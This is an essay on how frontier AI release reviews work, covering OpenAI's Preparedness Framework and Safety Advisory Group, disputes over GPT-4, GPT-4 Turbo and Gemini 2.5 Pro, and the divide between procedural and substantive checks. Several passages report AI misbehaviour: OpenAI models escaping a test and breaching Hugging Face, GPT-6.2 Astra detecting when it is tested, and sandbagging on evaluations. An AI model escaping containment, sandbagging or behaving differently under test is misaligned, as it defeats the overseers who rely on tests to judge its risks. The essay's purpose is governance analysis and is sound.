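# Procedural checks and safety judgement in the boards that review frontier AI releases

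## What a release review decides, and who decides it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current AI can do. A single model can write software, answer biology questions and work through long tasks on a computer, and its developer cannot predict everything people will do with it. Before a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new model, somebody other than the team that built it usually examines the decision. This is called a release review, and the reviewers may be senior staff, directors, trustees, outside testers or government officials.

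OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's path to its users: research, in which the company trains and tests the model in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which outside customers get it. A model has to pass a safety review to move up a stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems often go to staff first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to deploy a model internally than about how they decide to launch one publicly. In one internal deployment, OpenAI gave some employees a model that it had trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, according to its *Safety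 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

### From test results to sign-off

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test models for severe risks and respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve. Nine of them define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

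The company usually tests the model and compares the results with its thresholds. If the model has reached one, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model itself. It then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and somebody approves or refuses the release. Test scores are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists outside research, consultation with experts and experience with models already in use. Some developers now arrange such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

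Under Meta's framework, a leadership team can ask for more testing or information, ask for more safeguards, or approve the model at the end of this process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that protocol at 75% and identified one weakness, a lack of detail about who makes the decisions and when.

### Three kinds of question

A reviewer makes both procedural checks and substantive judgements. A reviewer can complete a procedural check from the file, without forming a view on how dangerous the model is. A substantive judgement is a view on whether the evidence shows that the model is safe enough for the proposed use. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) draws a similar line between compliance reviews, which examine whether a company follows its framework, and adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its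 implementation are good enough for the risks.

The two distinctions do not quite match, because a framework can require a company to do something that people can confirm only by using judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Anyone checking compliance has to judge how good the safeguards are.

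Whether a model is "safe enough" also depends on a third question, how much residual risk is acceptable. A virologist can estimate how far a model would help somebody make a pathogen, and a security engineer can estimate how often a filter will fail, but neither is trained to judge how much of that risk the public should bear in return for the model's benefits. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes this as setting "normative thresholds" and lists it among the reasons AI risk assessment is so hard.

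Older industries have numerical limits on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours, and that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers set their own thresholds and mostly define them by what a model can do, with no figure for how likely harm is, so a reviewer may have to accept or refuse a risk that nobody has quantified.

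A release review can't be neatly divided into facts supplied by experts and values supplied by somebody else. A person who does not know roughly how large a risk is cannot sensibly accept it. Experts also make value choices inside their estimates, for instance when they decide how much margin to leave for a test that may have missed something, or when they choose a baseline. Many developers measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to some existing state of affairs. Ziosi and colleagues found that these developers use quite different baselines, such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If every company measures itself against its rivals' latest release, each step can look small while the total danger grows. The choice of baseline settles a good part of what counts as acceptable, even though it looks like a technical decision. That is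 one reason to take seriously the proposals, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, for public input or panels of affected groups when companies decide what risk is acceptable.

### An invented release file

Suppose a developer's framework requires a hacking test before release and a public report of the results. The reviewer receives a file containing a test log, which shows that the model completed 31 of 50 tasks, the version numbers of the model the company tested and the model it wants to release, and a link to the report. The file also contains a description of a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, and notes from testers who got past the filter four times in 200 hours. The last item is a memo in which the head of safety describes the remaining risk as low.

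| Question | Kind | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the required test? | Looks procedural, often needs judgement | The log, and a view on whether the test drew out the model's full ability |
| Did it run the test on the final version? | Procedural if the version numbers match, substantive if they differ | The numbers, then a view on whether the changes matter |
| Did it file the public report? | Procedural | The link and the date |
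| Does the score show that the model crossed the threshold? | Substantive | A reading of 31 out of 50 against a description in words |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Substantive | A view on the filter and on likely attackers |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Acceptability | An estimate of the risk, and a decision about who should bear how much |

Only the filing of the report is as simple to check as it looks. Checking whether the company ran the test takes somebody who knows about testing, because a weak test and a thorough one leave much the same record, with a date and a score in the log. A model can perform much worse in a test than in use. METR explains that evaluators may seriously underestimate what a model can do if they do not give it suitable tools, write good prompts for it or train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

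In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the Institute stressed that the results were a minimum and that the model's real abilities were probably greater. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the Institute's researchers on a set-up error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. If a framework required a test of breaking in from outside, the file would contain a completed test with twelve successes out of twelve, and a reviewer would need some technical knowledge to notice that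 the test had measured something else.

Similarly, a reviewer can compare the version number of the model that was tested with that of the model to be released. If they match, the check is complete. If the company trained the model for two more weeks after the test, somebody has to decide whether the extra training matters. That is a technical judgement, because extra training and new tools can raise a model's abilities considerably.

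OpenAI's experience with Astra in the summer of 2026 suggests that a test score may settle little by itself. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the company's announcement in August that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule this level out. It had not yet classified the model. On 1 September, after further tests and with more evidence, it concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI made both judgements on incomplete evidence, and in August it also had to decide what to do while in doubt. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

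A developer can avoid some of this by writing its criteria as numbers. METR quotes a framework in which xAI would deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. A reviewer can check that from the file, but whoever chose the test and the threshold made the judgement. A reviewer who checks only the result accepts both choices.

Four filter failures in 200 hours could be a good result or a very bad one, depending on how skilled the testers were, how quickly attackers share their methods, and what the model provides to someone who gets past the filter. Reviewers have little experience to judge by, since many safeguards for frontier models are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. A safety case would at least let reviewers challenge the reasoning, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that it cannot rule out dangers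 nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety.

### Who is lay, and on what

A lay member of a review body is a reviewer without professional expertise in the technical question at hand, so the same person can be an expert on one question and a lay member on another. A company's general counsel is an expert on whether the law obliged the company to publish the report. Counsel is also the right person to ask whether a trial among 300 employees falls under California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". The same lawyer is a lay person on whether a model could help somebody culture a virus, and a virologist on the same committee is lay on network attacks and on contracts. Whether a committee has enough experts therefore depends on the question, and no member's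 training gives them the last word on how much risk is acceptable.

Being lay is separate from being independent. An independent, or unaffiliated, member has no employment or financial tie to the body whose work is under review. On a question of biology, a company's lawyer is lay but affiliated, while a university virologist with no tie to the company is an unaffiliated expert. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from a mix of technical, ethical and legal expertise, and suggest that a board lacking some competence could invite, say, a member of the company's technical safety team to help interpret an audit. This is sensible, but the board then relies on an interpretation from someone whose employer wants a decision. Researchers have studied how lay members fare beside experts in research ethics committees and drug advisory committees.

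### How closely reviewers look, and what they can do about it

A standard of review is how closely a reviewer re-examines a decision someone else has made or proposed. The idea comes from courts that review government agencies, and three standards are enough here.

The lightest is a completeness check, in which the reviewer confirms that all the required steps and documents are there. For the invented file, the reviewer checks only that the log, the report and the memo exist and that the version numbers match. Any careful person can do this, but a file with a worthless test in it will pass.

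In a reasonableness review, the reviewer asks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, even if they might have decided otherwise. Here the head of safety would have to explain how the word "low" is consistent with four failures of the filter. If the explanation is coherent, the decision stands. An intelligent lay reviewer can find a flaw in the reasoning this way, but is much less likely to spot a false technical premise.

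The strictest standard is a fresh assessment, in which the reviewer weighs the evidence and reaches an independent conclusion. This takes expertise, time and access to the model, and may mean rerunning the tests or trying to defeat the filter.

These standards differ mainly in how much reviewers defer, which means accepting another's technical finding without re-examining it. Reviewers can apply different standards to different questions in the same review. A board of directors might defer to its testers on the score, check whether the case for the safeguards is reasonable, and decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

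Reviewers may be able to advise on a release, delay it or veto it. Advice leaves the decision-maker free to go ahead anyway. A power to delay lets reviewers hold a release back for a time, or until they get more evidence, but someone else makes the final decision. A veto means the release cannot happen without the reviewers' agreement. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of directors sits above them, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Whether such a request is advice or a power to delay depends on what happens when management refuses.

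The bodies that review releases most strictly do not necessarily have the most power over them. A body may only be able to advise even if it tests the model from scratch, while one that only checks whether the submission is complete can have a veto.

### Choices in setting up a board

Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper for companies that want an ethics board, but anyone setting up a review body faces most of the same choices. The first is what the board should be responsible for. It might oversee particular releases, contribute to risk assessments, review the company's risk management in general, advise the directors, interpret the company's ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. For releases, it could assess the risks itself, do a "sanity check" of existing reviews or commission an outside one. They warn that adding a board to the process may make other teams less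 thorough because they rely on it, and that this would be worst where the board can manage only the sanity check.

A board can be legally set up inside the company or outside it. An internal board knows the company and gets information easily, but management can dissolve it, and members who object to a popular product have little protection. An external board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding. Even then, the board cannot physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. In 2023 the authors knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI models.

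Boards without such powers can object publicly or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations effectively ended the board.

The paper recommends that nobody be able to remove board members for what they decide. It also expresses doubt that part-time members can properly review a company's risk management, because the work takes a lot of time and most of them will lack the expertise. A board will tend to do nothing if the required majority or quorum is too high, or if it can meet only when the company calls a meeting.

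An outside board also needs resources, above all information. A company can mislead the board, even unintentionally, by withholding material, sending it late or burying the important part in a long document. In 2026 laboratories began to try one remedy, the embedded assessor, a member of an outside organisation who works inside a laboratory with access to internal material.

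## Disputes over whether a release needed review: GPT-4 in India, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro

If someone decides that a review rule doesn't cover a release, no reviewer gets to ask whether the tests were sound or the safeguards good enough. Deciding on coverage can be a simple procedural check if the rule covers every new model. The rules at OpenAI and Google are narrower. They depend on how capable a model is, or how much an update changes it, so whoever applies them has to judge this before anyone has reviewed the model.

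### The board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company can release a new model to the public. In 2021 they set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds above which a model needs a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". The review includes finding out what the model can do. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said the board approves decisions by either company to deploy such models, which amounts to a veto. The board had no say over earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a given size. GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, was the first deployment that qualified for review.

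Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said staff from both companies sit on the board, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026). By that description, the board has no members independent of both companies, although each company's staff are outsiders to the other. Smith said the board "helps determine" when models are safe to release, a weaker claim than OpenAI's "approves".

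Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the test, and they learned of it from somebody else. Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, as Al-Sibai notes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. That is a broad base, but the insiders had lived through a fight over who should run the company and were probably not neutral about it.

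GPT-4 was above the threshold, since OpenAI called it the first eligible deployment, but it was debatable whether a test in one country counted as a deployment. A company could argue that it did not, because developers use limited trials to find faults before a release. However, Microsoft's own description puts the review before the *first* release, and a trial that includes members of the public exposes them to the model's faults as a launch would, though it affects fewer people. Microsoft in effect decided the question by going ahead with the test. OpenAI's staff on the board had the standing to object, but they could do so only if they knew about the test, so a joint veto works only if each company submits its own plans.

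The directors had a similar problem with GPT-4's features. In the winter of 2022 Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors could have checked this against a list of the board's approvals without any technical knowledge, but they had taken the chief executive's word. Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) that another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified in 2026 that the directors had also "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was launched without any communication with them.

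Toner said in an interview covered by Fortune (2024) that by November 2023 she and three other directors had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them. They dismissed him, but he returned within days after pressure from staff and investors. The disputes over safety approvals were only one of their reasons. Still, the episode suggests that the directors had few means of oversight. They had no routine way to find out that a release had bypassed the joint board, and dismissing Altman was far too drastic a remedy for a disagreement about one test.

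### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' supposed opinion

The second dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had found the model did not need to go to the safety board.

Murati gave her version under oath in May 2026, in a recorded deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal team clearing a new model to skip the board. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026).

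Murati now runs a rival AI company, which is a reason for some caution about her evidence. But she told the court that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, so her evidence is hard to read as part of a campaign to remove him. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony that he was dishonest and considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Newsday reported. The jury rejected Musk's claims that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The lawsuit was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle whose account of the conversation was right.

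By Murati's account, Altman decided whether the release needed review, citing a legal opinion that the general counsel did not confirm. She could contest this because she was senior enough to ask the lawyer directly. A more junior engineer might well have accepted the message without checking.

Lawyers probably could not have settled the matter, even if they said what Altman reported. They could have determined whether any law required a review, though in 2023 Microsoft was still describing the board as a step the companies had taken well ahead of regulation. They could also have interpreted the agreement between the companies, for instance on whether approval of GPT-4 extended to models derived from it. Counsel could have applied a clause that covered every new model by name, but both companies described the trigger as a level of capability. Whether GPT-4 Turbo was above that level, or could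 do anything dangerous that GPT-4 could not, was a technical question outside a general counsel's expertise. A legal opinion is also awkward for engineers to challenge, even when the disagreement is about their own subject.

OpenAI's later rules pose the same difficulty, even when no lawyers are involved. In the spring of 2025, security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI cited its framework, which applies to new or updated deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. Somebody therefore has to estimate the likely result of the tests to decide whether to run them. OpenAI also cited a 2023 post in which it said it would prioritise safety testing only for models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Under that rule, a model could lose its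 priority for testing because a rival had launched a more powerful one, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "experimental" release

In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking promises it had made at an international summit the year before, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Their open letter appeared on the website of PauseAI (2025), a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

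The facts of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release are mostly agreed. On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free. It presented the model as its most capable yet, Fortune (2025) reported, but published no model card, the document in which it normally gives safety information. According to a timeline by PauseAI, Gemini's head of product told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that this was because the company considered the release "experimental". Google published a model card about a month after the release. The legislators called it minimal and said it lacked any substantive detail about outside evaluations.

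The letter relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other developers had signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google had promised to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate". It had also promised to be open about its testing and to disclose whether governments took part. The legislators argued that these duties still applied to a model labelled experimental if the public could use it.

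Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google has said that the Institute received the model only after the March release, so its findings can't have informed the decision to launch.

Both sides have a point. Google had claimed only that the "experimental" label excused it from publishing a model card at that stage, not from testing, and the words "as appropriate" allowed it to rely on its own staff before the launch. On a narrow reading, it may have met the testing commitment. But nobody outside the company could check, because the model card would have described the tests. The label was also a poor reason to delay the card, since it describes how finished a product is and has no bearing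 on what the model can do or how many people can use it.

Google alone made the classification. Journalists could ask about it, and legislators could complain five months later, but the Seoul commitments were voluntary and gave neither group the power to overrule the company. California and the European Union have since written coverage rules into law.

### When Google DeepMind says review is due

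Several bodies inside Google might take up such a question. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Shane Legg, one of the laboratory's founders, leads an AGI Safety Council, which deals with the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A third body, the Launch Review forum, has the power to approve model releases, according to Google (2026). Above these is an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

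Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "critical capability assessment", the laboratory's main test for dangerous abilities, before a new frontier model's first external deployment. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

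A footnote also allows the laboratory to skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This exception can apply even to a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, although the more serious thresholds also require a safety case. Someone must still make a substantive judgement about the risk, but possibly without a fresh assessment to base it on.

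This is version 3.1 of the framework. According to Google DeepMind's list of versions, version 2.0, from February 2025, was current when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Under today's text, the word "experimental" would not exempt a model, and a release open to everybody would be hard to present as a trial with a few trusted testers. The company would still have some room to argue. The assessment would be compulsory if it treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as a new model, but if it treated the model as a later version of Gemini 2.0, the two conditions would apply, and the second depends on what the company believes. These rules are about testing, so they would not settle the complaint about late publication.

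The framework does not name the "appropriate governance function", though for most launches it is presumably the Launch Review forum. Its single paragraph on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" without describing them. An employee who thought colleagues had misclassified a release could not tell from this text whom to approach. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes it as an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

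### How wide the rules should be

There are good reasons to exempt some releases from full review. Developers produce many versions of each model, and most differ little from the one before. Reviewing them all in full would take up the time of a company's few biology and security specialists with bug fixes and changes of tone. Urgent repairs, such as a patch for a newly discovered way around a filter, would have to wait in the same queue. Limited trials can also reveal failures that tests miss, as OpenAI's staff trial of its long-running model did, and requiring a full review first would delay such evidence.

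Google DeepMind uses a lighter check to decide which versions of a model need its full assessment. After a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, it looks at the version's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and it may run shorter forms of its tests for dangerous abilities. Only versions that seem materially different get the full assessment. This seems reasonable for minor updates, but it assumes that general benchmarks will reveal a change in dangerous abilities. A model could improve at one narrow and harmful task without its average score moving much.

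Mistakes about whether a release needs review are also harder to find than mistakes within a review, because a release that skips review may leave no record beyond one person's recollection of what the lawyers said. Reviewers who wrongly approve a model at least leave a file that somebody can reopen. The people who decide whether a release needs review are often under pressure to launch, which gives them a reason to read an unclear rule narrowly.

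Small updates can also add up. Suppose a rule requires a review whenever a model's success rate on a hacking test rises by 10 percentage points, and a developer releases five updates that each add 4. If the developer compares each update with the previous one, the model gains 20 points without a review. If it compares each update with the last version that had a full assessment, the third triggers a review because the total gain has reached 12 points. Google DeepMind uses the second baseline when it looks for increases in capability, which closes the most obvious loophole.

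The case for narrow rules is weakest for the releases that caused these disputes. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were their developers' most capable models at the time, and neither could seriously be called a trivial update. Of the three, only GPT-4 Turbo might sensibly have been exempted, and the sensible way to decide was to ask people who could compare it with GPT-4 and to keep a record of their answer. OpenAI has since given its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, the power to settle cases in which coverage is unclear.

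## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: staff experts advise, the chief executive decides

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it promised to set up a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group reviews models that might cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It advises the chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, who decides whether to release the model.

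### The rules in force

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, sets out the group's procedure. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August the company announced a rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to early evidence that the Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in July.

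OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a release on 17 November, still sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical. Version 2 therefore still seems to govern releases, along with the requirements OpenAI has added since August.

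OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas of ability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each. A model that reaches High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development.

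| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or attacks such targets in new ways when given only a broad goal |
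| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

These thresholds are based on threat models, which are accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. The advisory group approves the threat models, so it helps set the criteria it later applies.

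### Test scores and the Capabilities Report

Every model that the framework covers first goes through automated tests. These measure proxies, because it would be unsafe to test directly whether a model would help a terrorist. The biology tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions on how to fix problems in the laboratory. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical.

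The testers try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could. They use its most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, and the best supporting software they have. Even so, OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release.

Staff compile a Capabilities Report for the advisory group, containing the scores and anything that might affect how to interpret them. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for more evidence from a "deep dive". A deep dive may involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies with human participants or tests by an outside organisation.

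Suppose the indicative threshold was 30 for the model in the invented release file, which completed 31 of 50 hacking tasks. Anyone can see from the file that its score was high enough, but that means only that the model *may* have reached High. The finding also depends on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The group could decide that the tasks were too easy to prove much. If the model had completed only 25, the group could clear it, or it could order a deep dive because the testers had spent too little time on their prompts.

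This is a reasonable way to use imperfect tests. A rule that treated 30 as decisive would be easier to check, but every mistake in the test's design would carry over into the decision. The freedom to depart from the threshold also lets a company under pressure to launch explain away an inconvenient score. An outsider who sees a model above the indicative threshold and a finding of "not High" cannot tell from the numbers whether the company made a reasonable allowance for an imperfect test or explained the score away.

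Test scores may also be getting harder to interpret. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual or perform worse than it can. Under Version 2, testers should respond to deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, by either finding a method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real capability. Somebody has to choose that limit, because it can't be derived from the test score.

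### The Safeguards Report and "sufficiently minimize"

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. They also present evidence of how well the safeguards work, assess the remaining risk and note any important missing information.

The safeguards have to deal with both malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. For a malicious user, OpenAI might argue that the model will not help, that its monitors will catch the person in time, or that only trustworthy people will get access. For a misaligned model, the company might argue that the model reliably follows instructions or that it lacks the access it would need to do damage.

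Much of the evidence for these claims is numerical. Testers can count how often they get past a filter, and security staff can time how long they take to repair it after someone publishes a new way around it. Staff are supposed to set a target for each safeguard and a way to measure it. A reviewer could check most of these results against their targets without judging how dangerous the model is.

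For the overall decision, the group has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets no such target for how unlikely the harm has to be. The group is to consider what the model can do, how harm could come about, how well the safeguards work, and what risk other companies' models already pose.

If the group is confident in the safeguards, it can then recommend release. It can also ask for further tests of how well they work or, if it finds them inadequate, recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release, such as access for fewer people. None of these options is an outright recommendation never to release the model, although the last blocks the release as proposed if leadership accepts it. The group must also "strive" to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible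 in most cases, but it means the safety reviewers must weigh the disadvantages of delay before the chief executive weighs them again.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had announced the change, but they would need to make a substantive judgement about both companies' safeguards to determine whether OpenAI's were still more protective.

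Under OpenAI's written rules, the group's review comes close to a fresh assessment, because members must reach their own conclusions about the model's abilities and the residual risk, and can order new evidence. But they work mostly from colleagues' reports, and OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with few new tests. For a routine update, the review could in practice amount to checking that an earlier conclusion still holds.

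### Who appoints the group, and who can ignore it

Under an appendix to version 2, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, a post that is supposed to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the other members can't outvote the chair. The group then sends its conclusions to leadership as recommendations, with reasons.

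Leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, or act before receiving them, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The chief executive or a delegate accepts any residual risk and decides whether to release the model, though the company's directors can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group's members as "internal safety leaders" from across the company. The appendix does not specify their number or qualifications. Each member is likely to be a lay person on some of the questions. The group can, but does not have to, seek an independent opinion from an expert on the relevant danger, who need not know much about AI. No seat is reserved for a member unaffiliated with OpenAI.

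The chief executive is also not an expert on most of the technical questions, and version 2 sets no standard for how closely leadership must examine the group's conclusions. A chief executive could read both reports and question the staff who wrote them for a day, or approve the recommendation from a one-page summary.

### One person to answer for the decision

The best reason to have the chief executive decide is that it makes one person responsible. If a committee of ten approves a model that turns out to be dangerous, each member can say they relied on the other nine, but a chief executive who personally accepted the residual risk can't. The design also separates the experts' job of estimating the risk from the chief executive's job of deciding whether to accept it.

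Leadership can act without the group, so it can quickly stop a release as well as approve one. If a serious flaw comes to light on a weekend, leadership doesn't have to wait for a quorum. The framework also has a fast track for such emergencies, in which the group handles a report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

The objection is that the person the group advises also chooses its members. If members repeatedly recommend delay, leadership can decline to renew their terms a few months later without giving a reason. A one-year renewable term offers almost none of the protection from removal that Schuett and colleagues recommended for ethics boards. Because the chair settles any disagreement, leadership would need to appoint only an agreeable chair to get the advice it wanted.

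The chief executive is also responsible for revenue. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). That gives the chief executive a strong interest in regular launches. A disaster would also be ruinous for the company, so the chief executive may still take safety seriously. But a release usually brings in money at once, while a severe accident may never happen, or may happen years later under a different chief executive.

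The objection is more serious if leadership can overrule the group without anyone else knowing, because it can then ignore the advice without consequence. Version 2 partly prevents this by requiring the company to document the group's decisions and reasoning, allowing employees to ask for a summary of the group's recommendation on a model, and allowing the directors to demand reports. This is an improvement on 2022, when the directors had only the chief executive's word for what the joint board with Microsoft had approved.

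OpenAI tells the public less. For major releases, it promises to publish its test results and "our reasoning for the deployment decision", but it does not promise to publish what the group recommended. Leadership could reject the group's advice and publish honest reasons for releasing the model without revealing that its own experts had disagreed. The argument from accountability would be much stronger if the company had to disclose such disagreements, because outsiders can hardly hold a chief executive to account for accepting a risk if they don't know that the advisers thought it too high.

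### The dispute over the Preparedness team

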